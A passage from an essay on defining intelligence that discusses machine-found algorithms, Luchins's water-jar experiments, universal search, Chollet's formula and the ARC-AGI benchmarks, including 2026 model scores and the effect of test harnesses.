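| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 1 | 10,240 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ | 10,240, less about two billionths |
| Yao and Liu, November 2026 | 0.99698 | 10,169 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | ½ | about 3,240 |

The table ignores constants, which matter a lot in practice. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the November result counts only the steps in which a circuit forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. It doesn't count moving data, and the weights may be huge or numerically delicate. Even for a million samples, the new rate could reduce the number of steps by a factor of only four or five before constants, so scanners will keep the 1965 method. The change is large for theory, because OpenAI also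 proved that no circuit of this kind can use fewer steps than a constant times *n*√log *n*.

OpenAI credits the November papers to an unnamed internal AI model, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It described its October work in more detail. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to a model and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, with about three hours of computing for each. In the prompt, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". The work produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results.

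The faster transform combines known parts in a new way. As Maier describes, the construction starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform whose weights are all plus or minus one. If a circuit processes many inputs together, with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial of fairly low degree predicts the result at almost every position. The positions where it fails are known in advance, and interpolation corrects the results there. Mathematicians have used polynomials and interpolation for centuries, but not to build a faster transform of this kind.

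The October release also contained a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The method children learn takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to *n* log *n* log log *n*, and in 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n*, which specialists widely believed to be the best possible. The model's algorithm builds directly on theirs and improves on it by a factor of (log *n*)^ε, where ε was at first 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers this an enormous step despite the tiny exponent. Earlier records were set by improvements of less than a factor of log log *n*, which any fixed power of log *n* eventually outgrows.

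Harvey concludes that an automated system can now do one part of mathematical research, solving hard problems, far better than any human. By Minsky's definition, such a system is highly intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence requires finding new methods could still ask whether the model found these algorithms or only applied a more general method it already had.

### Wertheimer's distinction and Luchins's water jars

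Psychologists drew a similar distinction within human thinking before there were computers. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, called repeating a learned procedure *reproductive* thinking, and called it *productive* thinking when a person works out a solution by seeing how the parts of a problem fit together. His book *Productive Thinking* (1945) describes a class that had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by drawing certain perpendicular lines. When Wertheimer drew a parallelogram standing on its end, some pupils protested that they had not been taught that yet, and others drew the usual lines and got confused. A five-year-old girl, who had learned only how to find the area of a rectangle, noticed that the slanting end on one side was what the other side lacked. She asked for scissors, cut it off and moved it to the other side to make a rectangle.

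Abraham Luchins, who worked with Wertheimer in New York, turned the idea into an experiment, published in 1942. People had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars, A, B and C, and an unlimited supply of water. In the first practice problem, the jars could hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same rule, B − A − 2C, solved four more practice problems.

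The next problems also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the rule works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does A − C (23 − 3 = 20). With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, both the rule and A + C work. After two such problems, Luchins gave people jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The rule gives 42, and only A − C works.

Most people who had practised the rule kept using it. In one group of first-year college students, 77 per cent of the solutions to the first two shortcut problems used it. People without practice almost never used the long rule where a short one would do. In the figures that textbooks usually quote, 64 per cent of people who had practised the rule failed to get 25, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had not.

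Warning people helped. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found the shortcut, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Luchins thought habit useful in its place but dangerous once "the habit masters the individual". Other remedies did less, and in a later paper Luchins and Edith Luchins described most earlier attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as quite ineffective. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments, quotes that paper on its support pages.

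Later experimenters reproduced the effect and looked at what strengthens or weakens it:

- Luchins had remarked that extra practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose.
- Winter and Ohlsson, in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, identified several strategies that people use on the jars, and found that whether people get stuck is related to how specific their strategy is.
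- *Einstellung defused* compared people who had real jars at a sink with people who could not handle any. Those who could pour the water were less prone to persist with the long rule.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in strong chess players in 2008. They set up positions with a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who saw the familiar mate tended to miss the shorter one, and their performance dropped to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The players who missed it said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares relevant to the mate they had already found. The effect was weakest in the strongest players.

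These results challenge the view that a larger stock of methods always makes a solver more intelligent. Five practice problems taught people a new method, and many then failed on a problem that almost anyone could solve without the practice. A defender of this view can reply that these people had a poor rule for choosing among their methods, and that the rule is itself part of the stock, so the failure doesn't show that intelligence requires anything more. The chess results give this reply some support, since the best players had the largest stocks and were least affected.

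The experiments are less informative about where new methods come from. Every student could subtract 3 from 28, so those who failed did so because they stopped looking or looked in the wrong place, not because they lacked a great idea. On the problems with a shortcut, keeping to the rule was fairly sensible, because it gave the right answer with only a little extra pouring, and looking for something better also takes effort. The girl with the scissors is a better example of discovery, but she too relied on a method she had learned, the one for rectangles. Wertheimer vividly described what productive thinking is like but did not specify a process that would produce it.

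### Creative thinking as problem solving

Newell and Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, proposed such a process in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1958). They had recently written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, partly by replacing a theorem with easier subproblems. For one theorem it found a shorter proof than the one in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that creative thinking is ordinary problem solving on problems that are new and difficult. In their view people call thinking creative when it meets some of these conditions:

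- the result is new and valuable
- the thinker had to change or reject ideas that others accepted
- the work took strong motivation and persistence
- the problem was vague to begin with, so that formulating it was part of the work.

A solver with good heuristics could meet all of these conditions by generating candidates and testing them, without any special mental process. Simon liked to illustrate how much a heuristic can shorten a search with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 attempts each, and open the safe after about 500. A bystander who can't hear the clicks might well attribute the burglar's success to sudden insight.

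The thesis has the advantage of explaining discovery by a process known to exist. Its weakest point is the condition about vague problems. Newell and Simon themselves say a problem needs a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and a vague problem has neither yet. The thesis explains the search for a faster Fourier transform well, because anyone can state exactly what would count as success, but it is much worse at explaining why someone started looking for one.

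### A fixed procedure that finds methods

For problems that do have a clear test, the mathematician Leonid Levin proved something stronger in 1973. A single short procedure, which includes no knowledge of the problem, will find a solution if there is one. For any program that would produce a solution, the procedure needs at most about 2^ℓ × *t* steps, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and *t* is its running time, including the time for the test. It works as follows:

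1. Choose a programming language in which each program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another.
2. Work in rounds. In round *k*, take every program of length ℓ up to *k* bits and run it for 2^(*k* − ℓ) steps.
3. Test whatever the programs produce. Stop if something passes, and otherwise go on to the next round.

A program gets half as much time in a round for each extra bit of length, and twice as much in each new round. Suppose a 20-bit program would solve the problem in 1,000 steps. It gets one step in round 20, two in round 21, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in round 30, which is enough. Because no program is the beginning of another, the runs in round *k* add up to at most 2^*k* steps. Round 30 therefore takes at most about 1.07 billion steps, and all the earlier rounds together add less than that. This total matches Levin's bound up to a small constant factor, since 2²⁰ × 1,000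 is about a billion.

Levin's search is almost the reverse of Block's machine. It stores no solutions and its program could fit on a page, but it can take impossibly long. If the solution is a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, that runs for 1,000 steps, the search could need up to about 10³³ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take up to 40 million years to finish.

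When asked for a factor of 91, this search may find a program that just prints 7, which passes the test but doesn't help with 85. Finding a method for a whole class of problems requires a test of whether a program solves all of them. In 2002 Marcus Hutter described an algorithm that uses mathematical proof as this test. It starts from any correct but slow program, such as the direct *n*² way of computing a Fourier transform. It then goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for proofs that another program always gives the same output within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best time bound found so far. Hutter showed that the whole process takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof, plus the time needed to compute the time bounds and a constant that does not depend on the input.

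In principle, running Hutter's algorithm on the direct method would have produced Cooley and Tukey's method, and later the method of November 2026, but the constant makes this hopeless. OpenAI's November paper is 41 pages long. At 3,000 characters per page and only one bit per character, Shieber's figure for ordinary English, it contains about 123,000 bits. The number of strings of that length has about 37,000 digits, and a fully formal proof would be longer than the paper.

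OpenAI's model took about three hours of computing to produce a typical October result. The model and Hutter's algorithm are both fixed procedures that can find methods nobody knew, so the enormous difference in computing time must come from which candidates they try and how early. This supports Newell and Simon's view that intelligence lies in arranging the search so that good candidates come first.

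Known methods can also speed up this search for new ones. The length of a program depends on the language, and a language can have short names for useful procedures. If a procedure takes 40 bits to write out and the language has a 10-bit name for it, any program that uses it once becomes 30 bits shorter, and Levin's bound for that program falls by a factor of about a billion. In 2004 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a version of the search that reuses its earlier solutions in this way. After solving some simple exercises with strings of symbols, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program worked for up to 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves.

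### What is left of the distinction

Universal search could make the requirement to find new methods empty. Levin's search is itself a method, and it covers every solvable problem with a clear test, so a solver that had it could never find a new method. Yet a solver that goes from *n* log *n* time to *n*√log *n* time does seem to have done something new, which can be described in several ways.

One way is to judge novelty relative to the methods the solver already knows. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out essentially the fast Fourier transform in about 1805, in notes published only after his death. Cooley and Tukey did not know his method and had to find it again. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The first kind matters for judging someone's intelligence, so Gauss's priority takes nothing away from Cooley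 and Tukey. With an AI model, there is usually doubt about whether a method was already in its training data. The multiplication algorithm avoids that doubt because specialists believed that no such algorithm existed.

However, a method can be more or less new, and checking whether it was already in the stock gives only a yes-or-no answer. Yao and Liu kept the circuit of an earlier construction, tightened some numerical estimates, and raised a fixed parameter from 7,760 to 11,640. This increased the certified saving in the exponent by 5.9 billionths. An AI coding system helped throughout. The bound was new, but few people would call it a new way of computing Fourier transforms. Nobody gave Luchins's students the rule A − C, but it was one subtraction away from what they knew.

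Measuring how much search a method takes handles these cases better. A score based on Levin's bound adds the length of the shortest successful program, in bits, to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, counting each procedure the solver already has as a short name. The 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps scores about 30, and each further point means twice as much work. A method the solver already has scores very little, a slight variation somewhat more, and a faster Fourier transform a great deal. Applying a known method and finding a new one are therefore far apart on the same scale, with no sharp boundary between them. Nobody can calculate the score for a human being, and the scale also leaves out the order in which a particular solver tries methods. For example, the rule that Luchins taught made people much less likely to find A − C, even though it did not make A − C any more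 complicated.

Whether a system is applying a known method or finding a new one also depends on the level at which it is described. Each step of Levin's search applies a rule, and so does each multiplication inside OpenAI's model. If the brain works by physical laws, something similar is true of each nerve cell in a mathematician. The search, model or mathematician as a whole may still have found something new. If Block is right about machines that work from general principles, the credit does not go to whoever wrote the procedure. Levin had not thought of the programs his search would find, and Harvey remarks that OpenAI's employees mostly do not understand the papers they released.

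Many people still find discovery less impressive once they can see the computation behind it. Minsky held that people call a mental process intelligent only until they understand it. He compared the word to the phrase "the unexplored regions of Africa", which stops applying to a place as soon as somebody explores it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler similarly said that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. A day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the model's proofs, if any. On Minsky's account, the model would seem especially intelligent for the moment, and less so as people explained its proofs.

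Minsky and Tesler were probably right about how people use the word "intelligence", but a definition need not follow that usage. Students can now learn in an afternoon the trick of splitting even from odd measurements, but that doesn't mean it was easy to find in 1965. Sometimes an explanation does give a good reason to withdraw credit. Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program loses credit because its ready-made rules left it almost no search to do. Levin's procedure does a great deal of search, all of it blind. Those who call a solver intelligent if it finds new methods at all will count this as very slow intelligence, while Newell and Simon thought that intelligence lets a solver avoid blind search.

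A definition that requires new methods therefore has to specify what the solver starts with and how much it may search. François Chollet tried to control the starting point in his ARC tests, which use small grid puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to every solver.

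## Whether learning belongs in the definition

Chollet designed the ARC tests to go with a definition of intelligence as the ability to learn. Under that definition, existing skill is only what the ability has produced so far. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had already expressed this idea in the 1921 symposium, where he defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". On this view, two pupils who do long division equally well can differ in intelligence if one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed a term.

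One reason to accept the definition is that nobody can foresee all the problems a solver will meet. Its existing methods may be useless on a new problem, but a quick learner can soon acquire what it needs. The definition also explains why Block's lookup table seems so stupid, since nothing the judge types improves it. The main reason to hesitate is that some very capable solvers no longer learn.

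### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded to run the tests, still quotes this definition.

Chollet turned this into a formula. Without most of its subscripts, it is:

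*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The important part is the fraction at the end, which has three terms:

- *G* is *generalisation difficulty*. It is the share of the solution that would still be missing if the learner had the best possible method for the training examples and nothing more than its prior knowledge to add. If practice covers everything in the test, *G* is zero.
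- *P* is *prior knowledge*, the share of the solution that the learner had before it started.
- *E* is *experience*, the relevant information that the training examples offered, counting only what the learner did not already have at the time.

Chollet measures all three against the length of the shortest program that performs the task with a skill level of at least *θ*. The value placed on the task is *w*. A learner might get different series of training examples, so the sum runs over the possible series and weights each by its probability, *p*.

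Suppose that Ann and Ben reach the same skill at a task, Ann from 10 examples and Ben from 1,000. To keep things simple, set *w* and *θ* to 1 and give each of them a single series of examples. Both start with a tenth of the solution (*P* = 0.1), and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Each example offers, on average, 9 per cent of the solution that the learner does not yet have. Ann absorbs all of it, so her experience is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Ben forgets nearly everything, so the same information counts again each time an example offers it, and his experience is 1,000 × 0.09 = 90. Their scores are:

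- Ann: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5
- Ben: 0.5 / (0.1 + 90) = 0.0055

Ann scores about 90 times as high as Ben for the same skill. A solver with the whole solution built in needs no examples, but it scores zero because it has nothing left to generalise. Block's table and Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program therefore get no credit for the answers and rules that people put into them.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real learner, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula also ignores computing time and energy, though Chollet notes that it could include them. The scores also depend on which tasks are averaged. Chollet accepts this and recommends tasks that people can do, on the grounds that human intelligence is the kind we know how to recognise.

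### Solvers that no longer learn

Engineers can train a chess program until it beats every human player and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing from later games. The frozen program scores zero under Chollet's formula. It already has the solution to chess, so the generalisation difficulty for chess is zero, and it can never reach the required skill at anything else.

Chollet intended this result. In the 2019 paper, he argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a single task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the skill alone reveals little about the system. He has since compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that builds roads.

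The comparison fits the chess program better than it fits a doctor near retirement who has stopped learning but still diagnoses unusual cases correctly. Most people would call that doctor intelligent, even if they found out the doctor had been a slow student.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, handles such cases by distinguishing the useful structure a system has from how efficiently it gains more. "Useful internal structure" is the information a system carries about the parts of its future that matter to its survival or goals, beyond what its past observations already supply. *Acquisition efficiency* is the amount of useful structure the system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency, but Djordjevic maintains that it still has intelligence. It keeps its useful structure and may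 still have a wide adaptive reach, Djordjevic's term for the range of environments in which a system can succeed.

A small example in the paper shows how these quantities can differ. Three agents each see two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. After eight rounds of training, one agent has learned the rule, another has memorised all four combinations, and the third has memorised only the irrelevant bit. Energy is in units of the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit.

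| What the agent has learned | Useful information | Energy used | Acquisition efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| All four combinations | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| The irrelevant bit | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents do equally well in training. When the environment contains more irrelevant bits, the memorised combinations often fail, but the rule still works. If training then stops permanently, efficiency falls to zero for all three agents, but their reach doesn't change. Djordjevic assumed the energy figures based on how each agent's memory works, so the example illustrates the distinction between efficiency and reach but does not test it. The distinction is still useful because researchers can report the two quantities separately instead of arguing about which one deserves the name "intelligence".

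The best known human case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon, William Scoville, tried to relieve his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could form hardly any lasting memories of facts or events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Yet his measured IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures.

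If intelligence were the capacity to acquire lasting knowledge, H.M.'s 1953 brain surgery would have removed most of his intelligence, and intelligence tests would not have detected the loss. It is more natural to say that he remained intelligent but had a terrible memory. However, part of his test score came from crystallised ability, such as vocabulary he had learned before the surgery.

However, H.M. could still learn some things. Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering any earlier attempts. He could also hold information in mind for as long as he kept attending to it, which is long enough to work out an unfamiliar pattern in a test item. His case is therefore strong evidence against equating intelligence with lasting learning, but much weaker evidence against a definition that requires a solver to work out something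 new on the spot.

### Do intelligence tests predict learning?

If intelligence is the capacity to learn, people with high intelligence scores should improve faster than others when they practise something. In the 1930s, Woodrow tested this by having university students practise simple tasks, such as adding and solving anagrams, over several weeks. Their gains correlated only weakly with their intelligence scores, and people who gained a lot on one task did not reliably gain a lot on another. In a 1946 review, *The Ability to Learn*, Woodrow concluded that the ability to learn cannot be identified with what intelligence tests measure, which undercut his own 1921 definition.

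Weak correlations between intelligence and gains are hard to interpret, because a gain is the difference between two scores and contains the random error of both. For example, if a test has a reliability of 0.9, 90 per cent of the variance in its scores reflects real differences rather than random error. If scores before and after practice correlate 0.8 and are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 between gains and intelligence would then be measured as about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40, even if the intelligence test also has a reliability of 0.9. People who start with high scores may also have less room to improve.

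In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues estimated each student's starting level and rate of improvement per opportunity to practise a skill, rather than using simple gain scores. They used 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets, in which students from primary school to university practised mathematics, science or languages with educational software. After the usual lectures and reading, students in the lower half began at about 55 per cent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 per cent. But nearly all improved at a similar rate, about 2.5 percentage points per opportunity.

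Koedinger and colleagues measured the rate of learning in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The typical gain was 0.1 per practice opportunity. At that rate, a student who starts at 55 per cent correct needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80 per cent, and one who starts at 75 per cent needs about 3. A teacher would probably call the first student a slow learner, although both are learning at the same rate.

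The result seriously challenges the idea that people differ greatly in how fast they learn, but it is limited evidence about intelligence, which the study did not measure. The software split each course into small skills and corrected mistakes at once, so students did not have to work out what they were supposed to be learning, and intelligence may help with exactly that. The students also started at different levels, even though they had been through the same lectures. Some may have known more beforehand, but some may have learned more from the lectures.

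Other studies do find a link. In a 2009 study, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested 169 adolescents on tasks that require learning arbitrary associations. In one task, a word appears on a screen, each of three keys brings up a different second word, and people have to remember which key goes with which pair. Those who learned the associations well tended to score higher on general intelligence, even after the researchers allowed for processing speed and for working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English schoolchildren and reported in 2007 that general ability at 11 correlated 0.81 with overall examination results at 16. That figure partly reflects what the children already knew at 11, so it measures accumulated learning more than how fast they learned.

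These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of learning. Intelligence scores predict fairly well how much people learn from complicated material that nobody has broken down for them, but they poorly predict how fast people improve at a simple task with repetition. Someone who accepts Woodrow's original definition can answer that the tests measure the wrong thing, and no correlation could refute that. But the definition then does poorly on Carnap's criterion of similarity to usage, since psychologists have for a century used "intelligence" for something that barely correlates with improvement through practice.

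### The grid puzzles

Since nobody can compute Chollet's formula, he built a test meant to hold the formula's terms fixed, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer that rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the rest.

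The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet believes all people share from early in life, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This is meant to equalise prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, which limits experience. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on a later version of the test, people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle.

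Machines made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score was still around 34 per cent in early 2024, although developers had by then increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold. Later in 2024 the top competition score rose to 55.5 per cent, and entrants that year found that it helped to keep training a model during the test on each puzzle's own examples. This is good evidence that the puzzles measured learning, because a chance to learn raised the scores when far more knowledge had made little difference.

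ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It tested them on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per puzzle on average. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had reached 91.25 per cent and that three other teams had also passed 85 per cent. Competition entries run without internet access, so they cannot use the largest commercial models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

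High scores on the grid puzzles no longer show what Chollet intended them to show. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

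Chollet's formula counts all that practice as experience, which lowers a model's intelligence score even as its skill rises. But the test measures only skill. Its designers can decide how many examples a solver sees during a puzzle, though they can't control what it saw before the test.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The solver plays small games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the solver to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

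The designers wanted practice on one game to be less useful for another, so they compared the lengths of programs that could play them. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would win no more than once in 10,000 tries. Most of the games are secret, including a set of 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

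The score compares the number of actions a solver takes with the number a human takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the solver takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h* / *a*)², with a cap for solvers that beat the baseline by a wide margin. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. When a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25 per cent, where a plain ratio would have given it 50. A model that needs 100 actions would get 1 per cent under the formula, but in practice ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions, so this run would end at 50 and score zero.

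Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores 6/15 × 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the game.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computing it does. This follows Chollet's formula, which has a term for experience but none for computing time.

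The human baseline is less demanding than it may sound. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation says on this basis that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which does not imply that a typical person would finish them all. For each level, the baseline in *ARC-AGI-3* is the middle performer among only those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even.

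### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At the launch every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.50 per cent with only a short prompt that told it to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by two slightly newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one game Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these actions to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching key shapes for the brick-breaking game *Breakout* and wasted its moves as a result, much as Luchins's students persisted with the rule they had practised.

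Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3 per cent with two general settings from OpenAI's own interface, one that retained the reasoning and one that summarised older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considered such settings fair if they were available to every customer and nobody had developed them for the test.

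ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date (2026) | System | Test setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | short prompt, no added software | 0.50% |
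| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official harness | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings for retaining and summarising | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official harness | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
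| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | competition entry, no internet access | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the human baseline for September as the median number of actions among players who completed a level, from tests of about 500 people with no special experience of puzzles. With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

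The model's notes give some idea of how it learned. For each game, it used its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. When researchers also let it write programs, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols.

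GPT-6 Astra's situation in the Standard harness resembles H.M.'s. It reasons as well as it does with the Provider Adapter, but it loses whatever it has not written down. Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum lifted its score in the Standard harness from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning turned off, so retaining what it had worked out mattered more than extra reasoning. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players remembered their earlier moves and thoughts. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

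The results also weaken the objection that a trained model scores zero on a pure efficiency measure because it no longer learns. Even with fixed parameters, the model can learn the rules of a game through its notes and reasoning, though what it learns may disappear when the game ends unless someone saves it. Such a model has a large permanent stock of knowledge and also learns quickly but temporarily, a combination that neither Woodrow nor Humphreys had any reason to consider.

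By the test's own measure, a machine has learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical successful person. It is much harder to say whether the machine is more intelligent by Chollet's full definition, because his formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a solver gains during the game. OpenAI's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the machine had practiced on similar games before the test. People also bring a lifetime of experience, often including video games, and nobody has a way to measure their prior experience and the machine's on one scale.

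Cost is another difference. The 99.9 per cent result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This gap matters to anyone choosing between the system and a person for a job, but it matters less for the definition, because both figures mostly reflect prices and wages.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. When scores did rise rapidly, ARC Prize called it a major milestone but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable and each has a fixed end. This is consistent with its definition, since the games test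 only a narrow range of the skills a human can acquire.

### Inferring a goal and choosing one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, and describes it as identifying desirable states without instructions. ARC Prize has said that the games reward the ability to "set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". This wording is too strong. Each game has a winning condition that its designer wrote before anyone played it, and the prompt in the official test gave the model the goal of winning. The model has to find out what winning consists of.

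In Newell and Simon's terms, the test for a solution is hidden in these games, and the solver has to discover it by experiment. That is harder than most test items, where the instructions state the goal, and GPT-5.5's trouble with the supposed *Breakout* shows how easily a solver can pursue the wrong one. But players don't choose the goal, which is the same for all of them. A player who ignored it and spent the session making symmetrical patterns with the blocks would have chosen a goal, but would score zero. Players don't choose their problems either, because ARC Prize decides which games they play.

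The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. In September the foundation was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A test of invention would come closer to what Wertheimer called productive thinking than the grid puzzles do. But the people who write the tasks could still choose the problems.

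## Whether motivation belongs in the definition

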